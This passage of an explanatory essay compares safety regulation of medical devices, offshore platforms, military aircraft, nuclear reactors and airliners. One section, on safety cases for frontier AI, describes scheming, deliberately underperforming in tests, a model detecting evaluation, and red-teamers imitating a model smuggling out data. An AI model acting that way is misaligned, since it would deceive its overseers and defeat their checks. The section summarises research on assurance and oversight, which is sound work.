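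In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, FDA replies that it reviews safety data in every application, and that the average application has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. It has barred 1,758 devices from use as predicates, most of them since 2012. It also argues that putting moderate-risk devices through premarket approval would delay treatment and divert staff from riskier products.

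Both sides cite recalls, which manufacturers start to remove or correct a faulty device. The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order to device classes, so class I recalls are the most serious. They cover defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Dubin and colleagues followed devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
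|---|---|---|
| Share of all recalls | 97% | 3% |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Because 99% of the devices took the 510(k) route, the first row doesn't show that 510(k) review is worse. The other two rows don't show that it is better either, because devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous by definition. The FDA also watches those devices more closely after approval, so it is more likely to hear about their faults.

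Comparisons among 510(k) devices are more informative. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had had a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. The rules allowed manufacturers to use such predicates. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a larger study of 35,176 devices, found an average recall probability of 11.4%. The probability was about 9 percentage points higher for devices citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls than for those citing none.

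The FDA responded that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be compared with the more than 120,000 devices that had used the pathway, according to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, a news report republished by the National Center for Health Research. This is a fair defence of the average device, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a recognisable minority has a much higher risk. The studies can't prove that the predicates caused the later recalls, since some kinds of device may be more prone to faults. Even so, requiring a manufacturer to show that it has fixed the predicate's fault would be a small change compared with replacing the whole system.

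Stricter review before sale would not catch every problem. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that researchers at Yale and elsewhere followed 193 high-risk treatment devices with premarket approval and found that 35% later had a serious recall. The main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

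### The Philips recall

Regulators therefore also need a way to withdraw a device. In the United States, manufacturers usually withdraw devices themselves. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. The manufacturer writes a plan, notifies customers and repairs or collects the devices, while the FDA classifies the danger and monitors progress. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distribution and, after offering a hearing, order a recall. It received this power in 1990 and has used it four times, but not since 1992.

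In June 2021, Philips Respironics recalled ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The recall eventually covered 15 million devices worldwide. Foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and users could inhale the particles or chemicals it released.

Warnings had existed for years. NBC Chicago reported that FDA inspectors later found a 2015 email implying that a customer had told Philips about the problem, and at least 14 tests or assessments from 2016 onwards. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips had sent the FDA hundreds of complaints about the machines between 2011 and 2021, none of which led to a public alert. According to Sleep Review, Philips counted only 30 reports about the foam before late April 2021, none of which mentioned an injury or death. The two counts may differ because complaints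 of "contamination" did not always mention foam. In the year after Philips announced the problem, it filed more than 20,000 reports. A reporting system that relies on users to connect their symptoms with a hidden part can miss a fault until somebody tells them about it.

The withdrawal was also slow, according to an FDA chronology. Philips expected to finish repairs and replacements within about a year of September 2021. That November, the FDA disclosed that the replacement foam had failed a safety test in a similar device sold abroad, and asked for independent testing. In March 2022 it ordered Philips to notify users, because the company's efforts to do so had been inadequate. Some repaired ventilators then developed new faults, including foam that could come loose and block the air inlet. In April 2024, almost three years after the recall began, a federal court approved a settlement that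 restricted production at several Philips plants and required the company to carry out an agreed plan for replacements, repairs or refunds.

Many patients could not just stop using a recalled machine. The FDA warned that stopping treatment without an adequate alternative could be dangerous for some of them, and sleep apnoea machines were on its shortage list from September 2021 to July 2023. Withdrawing a device requires the same weighing of benefit and risk as approving it, but there are fewer good options once millions of people depend on it.

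The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021. Such reports do not establish the cause of death. Philips maintains that the foam caused "no appreciable harm" and agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault, ProPublica reported.

Some of the delay came from the regulator's limited powers and staff. GAO found that the FDA can't force a company to accept changes to a voluntary recall plan, and that FDA staff often have no time to read the company's progress reports. The FDA can overcome the first problem with an order, but only after finding a reasonable probability of serious harm, and in this case much of the evidence was in the manufacturer's files.

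## Safety cases and who must prove safety

Where the law requires a safety case, a company must present its evidence to someone else before operating and explain why that evidence shows the system is safe.

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a British standard for military contractors, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for using a pump on a hospital ward therefore doesn't show that the pump is safe to use at home.

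According to Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, standards essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce. Whoever writes a safety case must also explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, and a reviewer can reject the explanation. A risk calculation can be part of the evidence, but someone still has to argue that it includes the right failures and uses sound data.

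### A worked example with a weak link

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as its example. The table simplifies Hawkins's safety case and adds some invented evidence.

| Part | In the pump's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Argument | The makers have identified every hazard and reduced the risk from each as far as is reasonably practicable |
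| Evidence | Test results for the three hazards on the makers' list: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection |
| Assumptions | The pump matches its design document, users follow the guide, and the list of hazards is complete |

The last assumption is the weak one. Some patients are allergic to the materials in such pumps. The makers could have known this from earlier models, but the allergy is not on their list. Better tests of the three listed hazards would not help. A reviewer whose checklist required only a list of hazards would miss the problem, and adding up the three risks would give too low a total. The safety case at least states the assumption, so a reviewer can question it.

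The allergy is reason enough to withhold permission, even though it does not prove that the pump is unsafe, because the makers must prove that it is safe. Hawkins has them add allergic reactions to their list of hazards, along with a new claim backed by its own evidence. They must also explain why anyone should now trust the list, and give users a way to report hazards still missing from it.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

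On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and the fires that followed killed 167 men. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the government had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, for some of them. One involved the permit-to-work system, which is meant to ensure workers know what maintenance is under way. That system had broken down in an earlier accident, and its failure was probably a factor in the disaster too.

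Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspectors had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. He made 106 recommendations, which the government accepted, as Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, shows. The main one was that each operator should assess its own installation and present the results to the regulator as a safety case. The case had to cover:

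- the company's system for managing safety
- its controls on major hazards
- a temporary refuge for the crew, and the means of evacuation, escape and rescue

The resulting regulations took effect in 1993. Operators submitted safety cases for all 216 existing installations by the deadline that November, and from December 1995 it was illegal to run an installation unless HSE had accepted its case. HSE could refuse a case, and the operator could then ask for a review. The current regulations, from 2015, also let the authorities prohibit an operation if the precautions described in its safety case are insufficient, according to the regulations' *Explanatory Note*.

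HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) covers the regulations' first two years. By March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 safety cases. It had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent it. One drilling rig's owner could not show that the risk to its crew was tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain, so HSE never had to prove that the rig was dangerous.

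It is hard to say how much safer the regime made the other installations. At 13 of them, the operators' estimates implied that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction, and HSE acknowledged that the regulations were probably not the only reason for the improvements. In a small sample of cases, about 10% of the issues HSE raised led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest led only to clearer explanations or extra information. Some managers complained of too much paperwork, while HSE argued that operators fixed problems in advance because they knew somebody would check. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying.

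Two of HSE's findings would matter for any industry that copied the system. Some operators submitted cases for new designs too late for HSE's comments to change the design, because earlier cases would have lacked detail. More than a fifth of the workers surveyed also misunderstood who was responsible, thinking that HSE wrote the safety cases.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

A safety case can also make a dangerous system look safe. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no fire suppression system. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

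Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of his report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. He found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

This was a poor inference even before the fire. The fleet was ageing, the RAF had been flying it much harder since the late 1990s, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. As with reused software, a good service record is useful evidence only if conditions stay much the same.

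Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials had claims, arguments and evidence in front of them when they signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, but apparently nobody had tried to show that the aircraft might be unsafe.

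### Looking for evidence against the claim

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to discourage authors from assuming the equipment is safe. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write short risk cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also endorsed a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that projects often have someone with the skills to write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge it.

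An independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), began work in April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. But the Ministry of Defence has kept its old definition of a safety case almost word for word, so contractors still argue that "a system is safe". Haddon-Cave had proposed a definition based on whether risks were under control.

Unlike his recommendations for risk cases, the Ministry of Defence's 2023 standard requires contractors to look for counter-evidence, meaning signs that a system may not meet its safety requirements. Their engineering work must be "capable of detecting counter-evidence", and they must supply diverse evidence so that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument. Bishop explained in *Safety Cases*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly expects people independent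 of the supplier to carry out checks that could in principle disprove the claim that a system is acceptable. These checks must be able to fail, because passing them would otherwise add nothing to the case.

Hawkins thinks it is a mistake to leave all the challenges to an outside reviewer at the end, because by then the developer has a finished product to defend. He would have developers challenge their own argument each time they add a layer to it, record those challenges, and then submit the safety case for independent review. His proposal responds to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who has argued that safety cases encourage people to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Self-criticism helps with honest oversights, but independent review is still essential because a company under pressure to launch may raise only the objections it can answer.

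### Three arguments about frontier AI

Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI since at least 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into types. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause the harm. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind outlined such a case for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They wrote five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by scheming, and they found no worrying results among the models of the time.

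The weakest part of an inability argument is the assumption that testers found everything the model could do. The argument can also stop holding as models improve. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people trying to make weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model had this ability, so in this case the company placed the burden of proving safety on itself.

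If a model may be capable of harm, its developer can argue that safeguards will prevent that harm. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere sketched such a safety case in 2025 for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. In their sketch, a team of experts acts as a hostile model and tries to smuggle out confidential data. If they fail, the developer argues that the real model would fail too. The argument holds only if the experts are at least as good as the model at smuggling out data, and if the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test.

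If a model could defeat the safeguards, the developer has to argue that the model can be trusted not to. The evidence might come from observing its behaviour or from studying its internal workings. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Anthropic combined all three arguments in a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not consider this sufficient, so it also examined particular ways the model might do harm and what would prevent them. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with all the reasoning.

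Most outside reviewers see much less and rely on public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They can rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. When a company shares more, it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the review. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

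The timing problem that HSE found offshore is worse for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a powerful model could cause a catastrophe during training or while only its developer is using it. It proposes requiring a safety case before each new stage of development in a hypothetical US government project. But a developer can't test a model before training it, so a safety case made at that stage would have to rely on predictions from earlier models.

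### What an argument can do for weak measurements

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. The argument needs three things to be true, and an expert gives each a rough probability:

- the testers drew out the model's full ability: 90%
- the tests covered every dangerous task: 80%
- nobody will add the missing ability after release: 70%

If these three claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Thousands more failed attempts at the same tests would hardly change that, because the second and third probabilities would stay the same. Readers can see this easily when the argument is written out, but could miss it in a long table of test results.

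Adding a second argument can reduce the risk. If the developer also has a safeguards argument that is 80% likely to hold, and the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. But if the model deliberately performed badly in testing, the developer would have underestimated both the model's abilities and its chance of getting past the safeguards, so one flaw would defeat both arguments. This is a common-cause failure, like the burst tyre that cuts all three hydraulic systems.

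Nobody can yet justify such percentages for a real model, and putting them in a safety case could make guesses look like measurements. The percentages are more useful for deciding which premise to work on. Similarly, some offshore managers doubted the estimates of how many people would die, but many found the risk calculations useful for ranking hazards and planning maintenance.

A safety case can add rigour even when the measurements are poor, by showing which conclusions they can't support. But it doesn't improve the measurements, and whether the operation goes ahead depends on who decides. The drilling rig's owner had to leave British waters because it could not make its case to HSE, while the officials responsible for the Nimrod accepted a case with 40% of its risks unresolved. A developer writing an honest safety case for a highly capable AI model might currently have to conclude that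 nobody has shown the model to be safe. If the developer also chooses the reviewer and makes the final decision, it has little reason to publish that conclusion, and could release the model even if it did.

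## Conditions a system must keep meeting while it operates

A safety case describes a system as it was when the case was written. Pumps later seize and experienced staff leave, so regulators of reactors and airliners also set operating limits. Each limit is a condition that must hold for operation to continue, with a required action if the condition is not met.

### A reactor's technical specifications

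Every American power reactor's licence includes operating limits called technical specifications. The company applying for the licence proposes them, based on its safety analysis. The US federal regulation *Technical specifications* (eCFR) sets out what they must contain.

A nuclear reactor's safety limits apply to variables such as cooling-water pressure, and protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds a limit, the company must shut it down and may not restart it until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. Automatic systems must act early enough to keep the reactor from exceeding a limit.

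Limiting conditions for operation, which come up far more often, set the minimum that equipment must be able to do for the plant to run safely. A company needs one for anything its accident analysis relies on, such as a pump that has to start, and for anything else that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be important. If the plant does not meet a limiting condition, the company must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow, usually by a deadline. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a plant might run indefinitely with two emergency generators and for seven days with one, but have to shut down within 12 hours with none.

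Surveillance requirements are the tests and inspections that show whether the plant meets these conditions. Control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core, are a good example. Under the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021), a template that companies adapt, each rod must stay within 12 steps (about 7.5 inches) of its group's intended position. Operators typically check the positions every 12 hours, and move each rod slightly every 92 days to confirm that it isn't stuck. If one rod is out of line, the crew has:

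- one hour to confirm that the reactor can still shut down with a margin to spare, or to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons
- two hours to cut power to 75%
- 72 hours to measure how the core is distributing its heat
- five days to confirm that the safety analysis still holds

If the crew misses any of these deadlines, it has six hours to shut down the reactor. If two rods are out of line, the six-hour shutdown limit applies immediately.

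One limiting condition tests how well the engineers understand the reactor. The core's measured reactivity, or how readily it sustains a chain reaction, must be within 1% of what they predicted. If it isn't, then even when nothing has broken, the company has seven days to work out whether the core is fit to keep running.

### A failed emergency generator

Suppose an emergency diesel generator fails a test while the reactor is at full power. The grid still supplies electricity, so the cooling works normally, but the crew must now meet a series of deadlines. The table shows typical deadlines for a plant that has three days to make the repair.

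| Time since the failure | What the crew must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Checked the connections to the grid, which it must then check every 8 hours |
| 24 hours | Shown that the other generators don't have the same fault, or started them to confirm that they work |
| 72 hours | Repaired the generator |
| 78 hours | Shut the reactor down, if the generator is still broken |
| 108 hours | Cooled the reactor to cold shutdown |

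nostem's *TS 3/4.8 Electrical*, an unofficial study guide, gives the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for the Salem plant in New Jersey. If Salem loses both a generator and one of its two grid connections, it has only 12 hours to restore either one. Another plant, whose specifications the NRC has published, has seven days to repair a generator. A temporary note extended this to 14 days if the only problem was a fuel storage tank drained for cleaning and coating.

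The invented plant from the earlier event tree helps explain these deadlines. With both generators available, the frequency of core damage after a loss of grid power is 5 in a million a year. With one under repair, the frequency is ten times as high, but three days at that rate add only about 4 in 10 million to the chance of core damage.

However, a tenth of the generator failures in that example came from a shared cause, such as bad fuel. Until the crew rules out a shared cause, the chance that the second generator will also fail is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, which raises the frequency of core damage by another factor of ten. The crew therefore has to check the second generator long before it has to finish repairing the first.

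The company and the NRC agree on these deadlines in advance, much as the designers of a clinical trial set its stopping boundaries. The crew therefore doesn't have to decide at hour 71, with the company's revenue at stake, how much longer it is safe to keep operating.

### When nobody has done the test

Under the standard specifications, missing a test deadline counts as failing to meet the limiting condition. The plant must then respond as if the equipment had broken, even though nobody has found a fault. Of the rules described so far, this one most clearly stops operation because evidence is missing.

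The rule gives the crew extra time in two ways. A test is still on time if the crew performs it within 1.25 times the normal interval. If the crew discovers that it has missed this extended deadline, it can wait up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, before declaring the condition unmet. It may use this grace period only to perform the test, and only if it reasonably expects the equipment to pass. A delay of more than 24 hours also requires a risk evaluation. If the equipment fails the test or the grace period runs out, the crew must declare the condition unmet immediately.

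A practice question for operators, nostem's *Q96 — SR 4.0.3 Missed Surveillance Delay*, shows how long a plant can run between required checks. A crew last checked on October 11 that its emergency cooling pipes were full of water. The check is due every 31 days, so with the 25% allowance the deadline was November 19. The crew notices the omission on November 21 and has until December 22, 72 days after the last check, to do the missed one.

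In 1987 the NRC recommended a 24-hour grace period for late tests, reasoning that most tests find the equipment working, so a shutdown over a late test would usually close a sound plant. In 2001 it allowed a longer grace period, which makes the rule much weaker, and a company does not need the NRC's consent each time it uses it. Britain's boiler rules are stricter because they allow only one postponement. The explanatory notes for Crystal River 3, a reactor in Florida, published by the NRC, say the grace period was not meant as an "operational convenience" for extending test intervals.

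The grace period also depends on earlier evidence. A crew can reasonably expect a pump that has passed every monthly test for years to pass the next one, but they have much less reason to expect a new kind of equipment to pass its first test.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

Technical specifications mostly cover individual pieces of equipment, so a plant can comply with them while its management gets worse. The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process since 2000 to detect this. It replaced a system that critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective.

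The process uses two kinds of result. Performance indicators are figures that companies report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns). Inspection findings are problems that the NRC attributes to a company's poor performance. Each result gets a colour. For findings about reactor safety, the colour usually depends on how much the problem raised the core damage frequency.

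| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | Up to 3 |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | More than 3 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | More than 6 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | More than 25 |

If poor maintenance had left the invented plant's generator broken for a week without anyone noticing, it would add about 0.9 in a million to that year's core damage frequency, which is rated Green. A month would add about 4 in a million, which is White, and three months would add about 11 in a million, which is Yellow.

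The colours determine which of five columns a plant falls into, as set out in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | Inspectors review the company's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends |
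| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | A much broader inspection, an outside review of the plant's safety culture and a list of commitments; the NRC may order a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC judges the company's performance unacceptable | The NRC orders a shutdown |

The NRC puts a plant in Column 5 when the agency lacks "reasonable assurance" that the company can or will protect the public, for example because managers have repeatedly failed to fix serious problems. The NRC doesn't have to show that an accident is likely, but it does have to make a judgement that the company could dispute. No colour automatically puts a plant in Column 5, and without that judgement even a Red finding does not oblige the NRC to order a shutdown.

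In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the process were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. This may reflect good performance, but it also means the categories barely distinguish one plant from another.

### The 2026 revisions

The executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to make the process less burdensome. In January 2026 the Commission approved two changes to the treatment of White results (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). White findings that a company identifies itself no longer affect the plant's column, although inspectors still follow them up. A plant also now stays in Column 2 however many White results it has, whereas three in one area of performance previously put it in Column 3.

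The first change has a clear rationale because it stops penalising companies for looking hard for their own mistakes. The second was more controversial. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, argued on behalf of the NRC's staff that White results have limited significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, replied that the absence of such cases could mean the rule was working. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, called the second change premature because the first would already reduce the number of White findings that count. The staff estimated that companies had identified about 20% of White findings themselves.

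The record fits both explanations, since companies might avoid a third White result because the rule exists. But it weakens the argument for changing the rule to reduce burden, because abolishing a rule that no company has triggered for ten years would save very little.

In March 2026 the Commission also approved large cuts to routine inspections. A typical site with two reactors had required 2,012 hours a year. Together with earlier changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, the new programme would reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. King, who heads the NRC's staff, cited three trends:

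- Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years.
- Scrams since 2020 were about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Inspection findings worse than Green have been about 70% less frequent since 2015 than they were from 2000 to 2014.

The first two are better evidence than the third, because the number of findings depends partly on how hard inspectors look and what they count. Gavrilas reported that 35% of the 84 findings worse than Green between 2015 and 2024 came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The NRC's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, lists emergency preparedness and radiation protection among the areas where the agency will consolidate inspections.

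The NRC had also planned a new set of indicators to cover more of what inspectors check. It dropped the plan after companies said the agency already had access to the data it needed, and decided to review the existing indicators one by one. The NRC will record fewer Green findings under screening rules that took effect on May 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Companies must still fix the faults that no longer count as findings. But the NRC looks for wider management problems partly by counting findings, with thresholds such as 20 a year for human performance, so it could now miss patterns it would have noticed before. The Commission has asked its staff to reconsider those thresholds.

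*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording the March decision, requires the staff to assess the cumulative effect of all these changes and allows them to adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly. The target date for an assessment is December 2028, so the programme could run for more than two years before the NRC knows how well it works.

### Aircraft parts and equipment

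Airlines face similar limits. Some engine parts, such as the discs that hold the fan blades, could destroy an aircraft if they broke. The manufacturer gives each of these life-limited parts a maximum number of flights, commonly chosen so that only about 1 part in 1,000 would have started to crack by then. The airline must replace the part at the limit even if it looks perfect. If the airline has lost the part's records, it can't show how many flights the part has left and normally can't use it.

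The engine fan disc that broke apart over Iowa in 1989 had made 15,503 flights, fewer than its life limit of 18,000. A defect in the metal had started a crack, which the airline's inspectors missed. A life limit protects against ordinary wear but not against defects present from the start.

For most other equipment, airlines use a minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be broken when an aircraft takes off. The FAA publishes a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own, which must be no looser than the master list. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work. The list may also require a precaution, such as disconnecting the broken part or avoiding long flights over water.

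Most items must be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the category, and some have their own deadlines. The FAA can authorise an airline to extend the 3-day and 10-day deadlines, as long as the airline reports each extension.

### Twin-engine flights far from airports

American rules normally keep a twin-engine airliner within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at its speed on one engine. To fly farther away, an airline needs special approval, known as ETOPS. The aircraft must be of an approved type, and approval depends partly on how often its engines shut down in flight. The table shows the rates that the FAA uses, in shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours.

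| Maximum time from an airport | Target for the world fleet | Rate above which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 at first, then 0.02 after required improvements | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours is one shutdown in 50,000 engine hours. With two engines, the chance that one of them stops in a given hour is 1 in 25,000. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is 3 in 50,000. The chance of losing both engines is therefore about 2.4 in a billion for each hour flown at that distance. Halving the shutdown rate to 0.01 cuts this to 0.6 in a billion, because the calculation multiplies the rate by itself.

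The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. In 1983, mechanics left the O-ring seals off parts of all three engines on an Eastern Air Lines jet. The jet lost oil from all three and barely made it back to Miami. Airlines flying under ETOPS must therefore avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines. One engine's failure can also endanger the other. In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from as much as 330 minutes to 140, because long flights at high thrust on the remaining engine could crack its compressor blades.

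An airline whose engine shutdown rate exceeds the limit over 12 months must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days, but it does not automatically lose its permission. This is sensible for small fleets, because an airline with reliable engines could exceed the strictest limit through bad luck. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 80,000 engine hours, so two shutdowns would give a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine hours.

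### Do the limits work in practice?

Companies may try to improve an indicator without improving safety. A reactor operator who knows that one more scram will turn the indicator White has a reason to hesitate before shutting down, and a pilot might keep a damaged engine running to protect the airline's record. Regulators reduce this temptation by investigating a poor figure before they consider a ban. The NRC also makes it harder to benefit from a brief improvement. If a White indicator returns to Green before inspectors have reviewed the problem, the NRC opens a White finding that keeps the plant in Column 2 until they have. The NRC bases at least two inspectors at each plant, so it does not rely only on the company's figures. The inspection cuts make these inspectors more important, because fewer will visit from elsewhere.

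Extensions can also become routine. Many American plants can now calculate their own repair deadlines from current risk, up to 30 days, and set their test intervals using methods the NRC has approved. In a draft proposal, TSTF (2021), an industry group that works on technical specifications, sought more time in some circumstances to make repairs or ask the NRC for relief before starting a shutdown. Companies can reasonably argue that a calculation is better than the rough judgement behind the original 72 hours. In the invented plant, each extra day without the generator adds only about 1 in 10 million to the chance of core damage. But 30 days would add almost 4 in a million, and several such repairs in a year would add more. Extensions are easier to defend when the company has to record them and add up their effects.

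Shutting down is also risky. The crew has to take the reactor through a series of changes, any of which could go wrong, and the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. If a generator is already broken, the plant may depend on a grid that has just lost the plant's own output. Suppose a shutdown adds 5 in 10 million to the chance of core damage. In the invented plant, that is the risk from about four days of running with one generator, so a crew that expects to finish the repair tomorrow should probably keep the reactor running.

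This is a good argument for allowing time for repairs but a weak one for having no deadline, because the risk of continuing to operate grows every day, while most of the risk of shutting down comes once. A day after shutdown, the fuel is also easier to cool because it gives off less than 1% of the heat it produces at full power. Stopping a chemical process at a fuel reprocessing plant could make matters worse, so the federal rule makes an explicit exception. A plant that exceeds a safety limit must take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected process, unless doing so would further reduce the margin of safety. The rule for reactors that exceed a safety limit has no such exception.

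## Ordered shutdowns and groundings

Operating limits cover faults that engineers foresaw. When a new danger appears, often after an accident, someone has to decide whether to stop a whole fleet, usually before anyone fully understands the cause. In the cases below, that decision took between four days and more than a year.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

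Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure condition, two steps below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic therefore did not apply, and Boeing could rely on one sensor.

The classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance indicates that pilots should recognise and counter this kind of fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the investigators found no evidence that it had told the FAA.

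Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees in the first version to 2.5 degrees in the certified one. It did not redo its analysis of combined failures, and its hazard table still described the weaker version. Its engineers also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most of the pilots who were supposed to be the back-up had never heard of the system.

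After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed this history and concluded that Boeing had broken no regulations. The House committee took that as evidence that the regulations were flawed. The committee seems right, because a manufacturer could assume that pilots would respond quickly, use that assumption to justify a low severity class, and then do less of the analysis that might have shown the assumption to be wrong.

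### Flying on after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS repeatedly. On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle such a fault, without mentioning MCAS by name. The FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

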